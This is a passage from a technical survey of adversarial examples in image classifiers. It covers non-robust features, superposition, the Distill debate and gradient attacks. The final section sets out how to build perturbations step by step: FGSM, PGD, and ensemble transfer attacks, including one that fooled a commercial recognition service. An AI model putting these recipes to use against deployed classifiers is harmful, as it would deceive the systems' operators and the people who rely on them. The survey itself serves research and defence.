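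The objection is correct when the score grows in proportion to n, as it does when enlarging a picture only fills in pixels between existing ones. But if the signs of the weights are largely unrelated to the pixel values, the ordinary score grows only as √n, and the adversary gains an advantage as n rises. To see what happens with real pictures, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same images to sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side, trained separate networks at each size and attacked them all.

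Smaller changes were enough to fool the networks on larger images. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 between the smallest and largest food photographs. It fell by a factor of more than 20 when the task was to identify which AI image generator had made a picture. If the total ℓ2 size of the necessary change had stayed the same, it would have fallen by a factor of 39. Unlike the enlarged digits, the larger photographs contain fine detail that the small ones lack, so new features, rather than dimension itself, may have made the networks more vulnerable.

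Several theorems based on concentration of measure suggest that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. An image can be treated as a point in a cube with one axis per pixel value. If a region fills at least half of the cube, all but a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies within ℓ2 distance ε of that region, whatever the number of axes. At ε = 2 that fraction is less than four in a million, although two random images with 150,528 values are typically about 158 apart. If a class occupies less than half of the cube, almost all of its points are therefore very close to some other class.

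But these theorems assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the cube, and real images occupy only a tiny part of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. With volumes that small, one theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Their measurements show that vulnerability rises with image size, but not whether the data or the networks cause this.

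Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different geometric cause, the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They altered images of random noise until the network was more than 90% confident that each one showed, say, a cat, and then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard classifier of small photographs with 3,072 values each, the images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A region that extends in so many directions should pass close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

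The correlation between high dimension and fragility does not show which causes the other. The search for images starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the images found are still almost pure noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. The high dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured could therefore be a result of fragility.

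### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the data, and they formalize this with a simple model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, centred at μ for label +1 and at −μ for label −1. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier predicts the label of an input x from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a small shift there is informative.

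For this classifier, the size of a change δ is effectively √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures the change relative to the spread of the data. The limit on the adversary's change uses the ordinary distance √(δᵀδ), which people choose as a rough guide to what is visible. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is large by the first measure and small by the second.

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, because its class averages are four standard deviations apart, compared with two for the first. The best weights are 1 and 40, so an average example of class +1 scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second input by 0.2 subtracts 8 from the score, which changes the answer. The classifier is right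 on 98.7% of ordinary examples but only about 9% under the worst changes of that size to the second input.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that training against an adversary leaves the centres unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. In effect, the classifier treats every direction as noisier than it is, and the adjustment matters most where the data vary least. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy under attack rises to 79%, but ordinary accuracy falls to 86%, because the classifier has largely given up its better predictor.

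The model explains why robustness can reduce accuracy, although it does not have to. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar data set on which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training does not find it. The model's main limitation is that photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds.

Tanay and Griffin also trace adversarial examples to directions in which the data vary little. In their account, the boundary between classes can tilt along such a direction without improving accuracy. The strongest adversarial examples are therefore a symptom of overfitting, and a stronger penalty on the weights removes them. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the classifier is more accurate with the tilt than without it.

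### Superposition and interference

The superposition account attributes the effect of small input changes to how a network stores features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which are the outputs of its units. The network reads the feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up part of the others, which is called interference. Interference is usually small because few features are active on an ordinary input, but an adversary can activate many overlapping features slightly so that their effects add up.

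Suppose a layer stores 100 features of unit length, packed as evenly as possible into 20 dimensions. The root-mean-square overlap between two of them is √(80/(20 × 99)) ≈ 0.2. If x_i is the amount of feature i in the input and v_i is its direction, the readout of feature j is

x_j + Σ x_i (v_i·v_j), summed over the other 99 features.

If the features did not overlap, an input of length 1 could move this readout by at most 1, but with the overlap it can move it by √(1 + 99 × 0.0404) = √5 ≈ 2.2. An adversary who leaves x_j unchanged can still move the readout by 2. This calculation ignores the ReLU, which can block some of the interference. The effects accumulate as in the linear argument, but here the packing of the features determines the weights.

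### Experiments with toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the superposition account on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. An attack here is a small change to the input that raises the reconstruction error, since these networks do not classify anything. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When features are rarely active together, interference does less harm and the network stores more features.

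Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, but it dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Sparsity also changes the data being attacked, which complicates the comparison, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend rather than create it.

Intervening in the other direction, through adversarial training, reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. Average interference in the ordinary network examined was about twice that in its robust counterpart. The robust networks were often even less vulnerable than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

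*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of network to link this result to non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, with a thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes non-robust features and so leaves fewer features to pack into the network. But the experiment's design made that outcome likely, because the adversary's budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take, and dropping a weak feature adds little to the reconstruction error.

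Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification. Each input contains a few numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. To push an example from class j to class k, the best change to the evidence for class i is proportional to

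w_i·(w_k − w_j),

where w_i is the direction that represents class i. An attack therefore alters evidence for apparently unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap with the line from j to k.

Attacks found by following gradients closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This is weak support for the theory, because in a linear network the formula is itself a gradient. In a more informative test, the layer had as many units as there were classes. The network then stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted only if it left the right answer unchanged, which ruled out changing the class with the most evidence.

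In the transfer experiments, when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Correlating the evidence in pairs raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations led every network to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

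### Evidence from image classifiers

To study a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network because nobody has a complete list of its features, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. With the number of active features fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

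Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition, since densely packed features should be harder to separate. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might make the activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped less. Even if lower error does indicate less superposition, the result suggests only that making a large network robust reduces superposition. The test did not examine whether reducing superposition would make the network robust.

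Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention by placing a narrow layer before the final outputs of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how far the altered pixels pushed each class's score and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps. They left out the true class and the wrong class the model chose, because including them would have inflated the match. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

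These results show that overlaps can shape attacks on image classifiers, but not how much of the vulnerability comes from overlaps. The correlation describes what successful attacks look like, not how easily they succeed. Attacks also succeeded on the ten-unit networks, where overlap explained little. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

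### Comparing the explanations

The linear, non-robust-feature and superposition accounts each offer an explanation for three familiar observations.

| Account | Why perturbations look like noise | Why they transfer | Why robustness is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accumulation | The change follows the signs of many separate weights | Networks trained on one task learn similar weights | Nearly linear networks are easier to train |
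| Non-robust features | Some predictive patterns mean nothing to people | Networks learn the same patterns from similar data | The network gives up useful information |
| Superposition | The attack activates many unrelated features that overlap with its target | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | The network can store fewer features |

The linear account is weakest at explaining what perturbations look like. Tanay and Griffin point out that a perturbation that fools a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is easy to see and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Perturbations that fool deep networks are much fainter and look like noise, so something beyond linearity must determine their form.

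High transfer is compatible with all three accounts, so low transfer between networks trained on the same kind of data is more useful for choosing between them. If attacks exploit features of the data, they should usually transfer between such networks. The 5% transfer rate for uncorrelated evidence is easier to explain by how each network happened to arrange its classes.

The accuracy that networks lose when they are made robust could provide another test. If the loss comes mainly from limited storage, a network with more room should be able to become robust while losing less accuracy, but extra room should not help if the loss comes from giving up predictive but non-robust features. Widening a network would not be a clean test, because the network might use the extra room to store more features. A clean test would reduce the overlap between features in a large network while keeping the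 data, the features and the ordinary accuracy the same, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

The theories disagree about what makes a feature non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and the adversary's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the predicted class. Training two networks to use the same feature, with overlap in only one, would test the second view.

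The explanations can nevertheless all be true, because the simple models show that non-robust features and superposition can each occur without the other. The Gaussian example has two inputs and two weights, so nothing is in superposition, yet a small change makes the classifier fail. In the evidence-counting task, a network with enough units resists every attack on the same data, so the compressed network is vulnerable because of how it stores the classes. Linear accumulation applies in both cases, since it describes how small changes combine once the weights are set. Non-robust features and superposition are probably both present in a classifier trained on photographs, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes to its vulnerability.

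## Experiments that isolate non-robust features in trained networks

Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data to test whether networks use non-robust features. They used trained networks to build two new versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, because they could not directly delete one kind of feature from a photograph. In the first version, only robust features should predict the label. In the second, the labels look wrong to people, and only non-robust features should help a network classify ordinary photographs.

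### A training set restricted to robust features

The first construction starts with an adversarially trained, or robust, network. For a training photograph x, say of a dog, the layer before the network's final output produces a list of numbers, g(x), which Ilyas and colleagues treat as the features the network uses. They picked another training photograph at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its list as close as possible to g(x), and labelled the result "dog". The new picture has the features the robust network uses to recognise this dog. Anything the network ignores should be left over from the random photograph, which has no connection with the label.

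Next they trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without an adversary, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with features from an ordinary network.

| Training data and method | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
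| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust features only, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control pictures, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The table lists ℓ2 budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1. Ordinary training on the robust pictures produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The control shows that rebuilding the pictures was not enough by itself to produce this robustness. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, so the pictures did not just encode that network's parameters.

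The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The method also cannot check features that the robust network does not use. Ilyas and colleagues assumed that the pixel adjustments left those features unrelated to the label.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

The second construction has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
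3. Perturb the photograph, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

A person would consider the labels in this training set wrong, such as "frog" for a photograph of a dog, except where a random target happens to match the true class. The new network, trained only on these labels, still classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On a second data set, which pools ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%. Chance is harder to define there because 118 of the 203 pooled classes are dogs.

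With random targets, a dog's visible shape barely helps predict the label, since dogs appear under all ten labels. But the perturbation has pushed the dog's non-robust features towards those of a frog, and the network has to learn those features to predict "frog" on new pictures. It scores above chance on ordinary photographs because real frogs have the same features. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network's parameters, the second network would have learned patterns that do not occur in real frogs.

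The fixed rule is a harder test because a network can fit that training set by learning that dog shapes mean "frog", which would make it misclassify every ordinary dog. The network therefore achieved its 43.7% accuracy even though the robust features pointed to the wrong answers. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels by the same rule, the network matched only 16.2% of them, so it had relied more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones.

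In another experiment, an adversarially trained network generated the perturbations. Under the fixed rule, the new network predicted the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had mostly learned the visible shapes. This fits the theory, because a small perturbation can rarely change the features that a robust network uses.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. With only five architectures, this correlation is no more than suggestive, but it fits their explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features.

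### The debate in Distill

In August 2019 Distill, an online machine learning journal, published several replies to the paper, with its authors' responses. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argued that a network could learn from faint robust features in the perturbations. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and is robust because the attack can shift it by only 0.1, too little to reverse it. If target labels are chosen at random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the assigned label, but the attack always shifts it towards that label. This creates a correlation of 0.1, which is small but consistent enough for a network to learn from. If the two labels are swapped instead, the correlation only moves from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the original label rather than the assigned one.

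To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten features that he had proved to be robust. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81%, which is below chance, with the fixed rule. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure appears to come from the ImageNet experiment; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The linear classifier gives only a lower bound on the leak, because a deeper robust network might extract more. Because of the leak, the random-target result overstates what non-robust features can do alone, and the fixed-rule result is better evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that leakage occurs and said they had designed the fixed-rule version partly to control for it.

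*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten others that differed only in their random starting parameters. His attack searched for a perturbation that made the first network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the right answer. It fooled the first network about 99% of the time but hardly ever fooled a freshly trained one. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with this attack and a standard one.

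| Attack used to make the training pictures | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost nothing that helped them classify ordinary photographs. They learned to associate the visible shapes with the shifted labels.

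Nakkiran also built a data set with no vulnerable direction. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so it became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

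Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. Their thesis was that fixing bugs will not make adversarial examples disappear, and Nakkiran's results are compatible with that. They also pointed out that his perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing useful from them, which strengthens the link between transferring and being useful for training. They argued, less convincingly, that networks trained on the fixed-rule pictures rely more on the non-robust association than on the visible one. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, the standard attack led to more reliance on the visible association, 40.4% to 23.7%. Which association dominates seems to depend on the type and size of the perturbation.

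Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly, and used it to label all the training photographs. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 unaltered photographs that the first had labelled wrongly, and it reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels scored 91.04% on real digits. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, a process called distillation.

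Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but argued that the second network learns features from the first. A mediocre classifier might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network could learn that association from the wrong label. They added that distillation cannot fully explain the results, because the labels in Nakkiran's data set also match the first network's answers, yet the second network did not recover the first network's behaviour. This is a good reply to the claim that consistent labels are enough. But Wallace's results show that learning from wrong labels does not prove the presence of non-robust features, since a green background is visible. The evidence for non-robust features comes from combining a small perturbation budget with a fixed rule for assigning labels, so that the visible features predict the wrong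 class.

### Usefulness beyond ordinary classification

These experiments all measure a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images. They used contrastive learning (training a network to recognise altered versions of the same image as related), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion models (removing added noise). Non-robust features were much less useful there than robust or natural ones. The team therefore considers them shortcuts specific to one way of training, rather than features that any good learner would pick up.

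They also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features were still largely non-robust under a strong set of attacks, so a robust data set does not protect every kind of learner. Both findings undermine a broader claim that people sometimes draw from the relabelling result, that non-robust features are as real as shapes and only humans fail to see them. Neither finding contradicts the result itself, which concerns only the prediction of labels.

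Non-robust features may also cause errors when nobody is attacking the network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. Any two imperfect classifiers will differ on some photographs, so finding such photographs is weak evidence for this explanation unless tests of the mechanism also support it.

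### Separating features from adversarial bugs

The Distill exchange established that both kinds of adversarial example exist but not how common each is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to measure this. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more in the same way from different random starting parameters and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

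(change in the average output caused by the perturbation) / (typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes).

Both quantities are Jensen–Shannon distances, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a perturbation turns "cat" into "dog" for the attacked network, a score of 1 means the other four networks' output probabilities change as much as they would between an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog. A score near 0 means those probabilities hardly change, so the perturbation is an adversarial bug.

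On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet50 scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by at most one brightness step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps and 0.2% at eight. Exploiting bugs can therefore take smaller changes than exploiting features, while attacks with a larger budget mostly use features. Adversarial training protected against both, but 36.6% of the attacks that succeeded against the robust network at eight steps still scored below 0.1.

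A second test supports the distinction. The researchers flipped the perturbed images and slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured them, as they had the training images. Standard adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters that can change slightly with little harm, removed many of the bugs. At one brightness step, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to manipulate features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. SAM seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust.

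The measure equates using a feature with fooling similar networks, but one can occur without the other. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure may share weaknesses that are not features of the data. For example, similar data may cause their stored features to overlap in similar ways, as in the superposition account of Gorton and Lewis. The researchers also expect most cases to lie on a continuum between bugs and features, so the 0.1 threshold is only a convenient cutoff.

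### Non-robust features in the robust data set

The same researchers repeated the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and got similar results, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed rule. They also rebuilt the robust data set. A network trained on it classified 42.2% of images correctly when an attack could change each pixel by up to three brightness steps, but only 2.0% at eight steps. The adversarially trained network classified 61.6% correctly at eight steps.

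At eight steps, only 9.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 on the measure, so most of them used non-robust features. This result suggests that the robust data set does give some protection against bugs, contrary to one possible explanation. As a check, the researchers used the newly trained network to build a second "robust" data set by the same method. Its pictures mostly looked like their random starting photographs, as they do when an ordinary network supplies the features.

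The researchers conclude that the robust data set still contains non-robust features. They argue that a robust feature can combine many non-robust ones. A network trained without an adversary can learn some of these parts but is not trained to combine them robustly. This conclusion weakens the claim that the first construction filters out non-robust features, but the central result remains, because ordinary training on the changed data did produce a more robust network.

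### Biomedical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, applied the random-target experiment to five medical tasks, using scaled-down tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound images. Networks trained only on relabelled images scored well above chance on all five tasks in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Because the targets were random, robust features may have leaked into these results, as they did in CIFAR-10, and the experiment had no fixed-rule version to exclude this.

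Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones to estimate how much removing non-robust features reduces performance. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images with artificial faults such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Task and type of training | Clean images | Images with artificial faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
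| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on faulty images by 8 to 33 points in every task except pneumonia. Under attack, ordinary networks got almost nothing right, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%.

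A hospital that always used the same scanner might reasonably prefer an ordinary network, while one that expected poor or varied images might prefer an adversarially trained one. But adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the difference between the networks gives only an estimate of what non-robust features contribute. Mouton and colleagues also did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, which might have narrowed the gap with little extra effort. They used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and no data from other hospitals, so the gains on artificially degraded images may not carry over to images from a different hospital.

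### Adding an easy feature on purpose

The experiments so far try to isolate features that are already in the data. Researchers have more control when they add a feature themselves, because they know exactly what it is and how strong. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to study a failure of adversarial training.

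Adversarial training is slow because finding a good perturbation for every image usually takes many gradient steps. A faster version uses the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Networks trained this way often become robust at first and then lose all their robustness within a few updates, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The loss around each image becomes so curved that a single straight step no longer finds damaging perturbations, so the network stops training against them.

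Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a planted shortcut to every CIFAR-10 image,

x̃ = x + βv(y),

where v(y) is a simple pattern of +1s and −1s unique to class y and β is its strength. They then ran single-step adversarial training with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images does not fail.

When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern and became about as robust as usual. When β was much larger, the adversary could not erase the pattern, and the network became robust by using it. When β was close to ε, robustness fell to zero. In that case the pattern predicted the label very well on clean images, but an adversary could almost cancel it, so a robust network also needed the harder features of the photographs. Multi-step adversarial training did produce networks that used both. Networks from ordinary training used only the pattern and did no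 better than chance on the original photographs.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues interpret catastrophic overfitting as a training shortcut that lets the network use easy non-robust features instead of learning complex robust ones. Since they changed only the data, their experiment is strong evidence that an easy feature can cause the failure, and they reproduced the result on other data sets and with a larger network. The experiment is weaker evidence about failures at 8/255 on unaltered photographs, because no one has identified a natural feature in them that has the same effect as the added pattern.

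### Texture, shape and frequency

A network can also rely on the wrong visible features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and others that removed texture from ImageNet photographs to measure how much classifiers depend on texture rather than shape. Networks trained on the altered photographs handled some kinds of image corruption better. This suggests that relying on texture makes networks fragile when images degrade, but it doesn't show that texture is a non-robust feature, because an animal's coat can remain recognisable after a small perturbation.

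Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks where texture is the core feature and overall shape matters little, using images of tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces, as well as AI-generated images. They split each image into frequency components, from low frequencies (gradual changes across the whole image, such as shading) to high frequencies (fine detail). They then removed some components from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch.

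Removing the lowest frequencies from images improved accuracy by up to 10% on test images from the same source as the training data. On tissue slides, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. The gain on CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, was only 0.6%. A full image contains everything in the filtered one, so the original networks were not making good use of the information available. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data, where removing an easy feature let networks learn a better one.

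Şirin and colleagues tested which frequencies the original networks depended on by removing one component at a time from the test images only. Removing the lowest component lowered accuracy by 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue slides. Fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, and training without those frequencies recovered up to 40%. Blur had little effect on the original networks because it mainly removes fine detail, which they hardly used. Networks trained without low frequencies sometimes performed worse on blurred images, so removing one shortcut can increase dependence on another fragile feature.

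Among large pretrained models, removing low frequencies from images of ground surfaces improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a general image model, by up to 1.5%, but sharply lowered that of CLIP. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. However, they retrained only a final layer on top of each pretrained model, so part of the drop may have occurred because images without low frequencies were unfamiliar to the rest of CLIP.

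## Building perturbations against a trained model

An attacker who has a trained network can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to search for the most damaging change within the perturbation limit.

### Following the gradient

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with label y. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient once:

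x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Raise each pixel that has a positive gradient by ε, and lower each pixel that has a negative gradient by ε.
4. Reset any pixel that has left the valid brightness range to the nearest valid value.

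This attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and lowers the loss for that class instead:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

A linear classifier with three pixels is enough to show the calculation. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 3), its bias is −1.9, and it answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. When every pixel is 0.5, the score is

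2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 1.9 = 0.1,

so the answer is A. The loss for label A rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are the opposite of the signs of the weights: (−, +, −). With ε = 0.02, the pixels become 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48, and the score becomes

2 × 0.48 − 1 × 0.52 + 3 × 0.48 − 1.9 = −0.02.

The answer is now B, although no pixel's brightness has changed by more than about five of the 255 steps on the usual scale. The direction of each change matters as much as its size. Of the eight ways to move the three pixels up or down by 0.02 each, only this one changes the answer from A.

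For a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change exactly, because the signs of the gradient don't depend on the pixel values. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixel values change, so one large step can miss the most damaging change.

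Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here t counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel changed by more than the budget back to the nearest allowed value. A targeted version subtracts the step and uses the target label. In the three-pixel example with α = 0.01, the first step lowers the score to 0.04 and the second to −0.02. A third step would move the first pixel to 0.47, but the projection returns it to 0.48.

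PGD can still miss the worst perturbation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters by restarting the search from random points within the budget, up to 100,000 times for a single image. The searches ended at perturbations that were far apart but raised the loss by similar amounts. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. These results are good evidence about gradient attacks, but they don't rule out a worse perturbation.

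### When the attacker cannot see the model

Computing the gradient requires the network's parameters. An attack is white-box if the attacker has them, and black-box if the attacker sees only the network's outputs or nothing at all. Black-box attackers usually build the perturbation against a surrogate, a network whose parameters they have, and rely on that perturbation transferring to the target.

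In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs that five ImageNet classifiers all recognised and perturbed them against one classifier at a time. Each of the other four classified only 5% to 39% of the perturbed photographs correctly, depending on the pair of classifiers. But these changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Changes of less than 2 steps fooled the attacked classifier but transferred poorly to the others. An attacker who cannot see the model may therefore have to accept a more visible perturbation.

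Targeted attacks transferred much less well. The second network often made a mistake, but almost never the one the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues improved this by attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once. In the version that a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

−log(Σ αᵢJᵢ(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖.

Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target class, αᵢ is that surrogate's weight in the ensemble, and λ sets the penalty for changing the image. A large share of the resulting images transferred with the target label. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data were unknown to the researchers. The reasoning is that an image that fools several networks probably exploits something they share.

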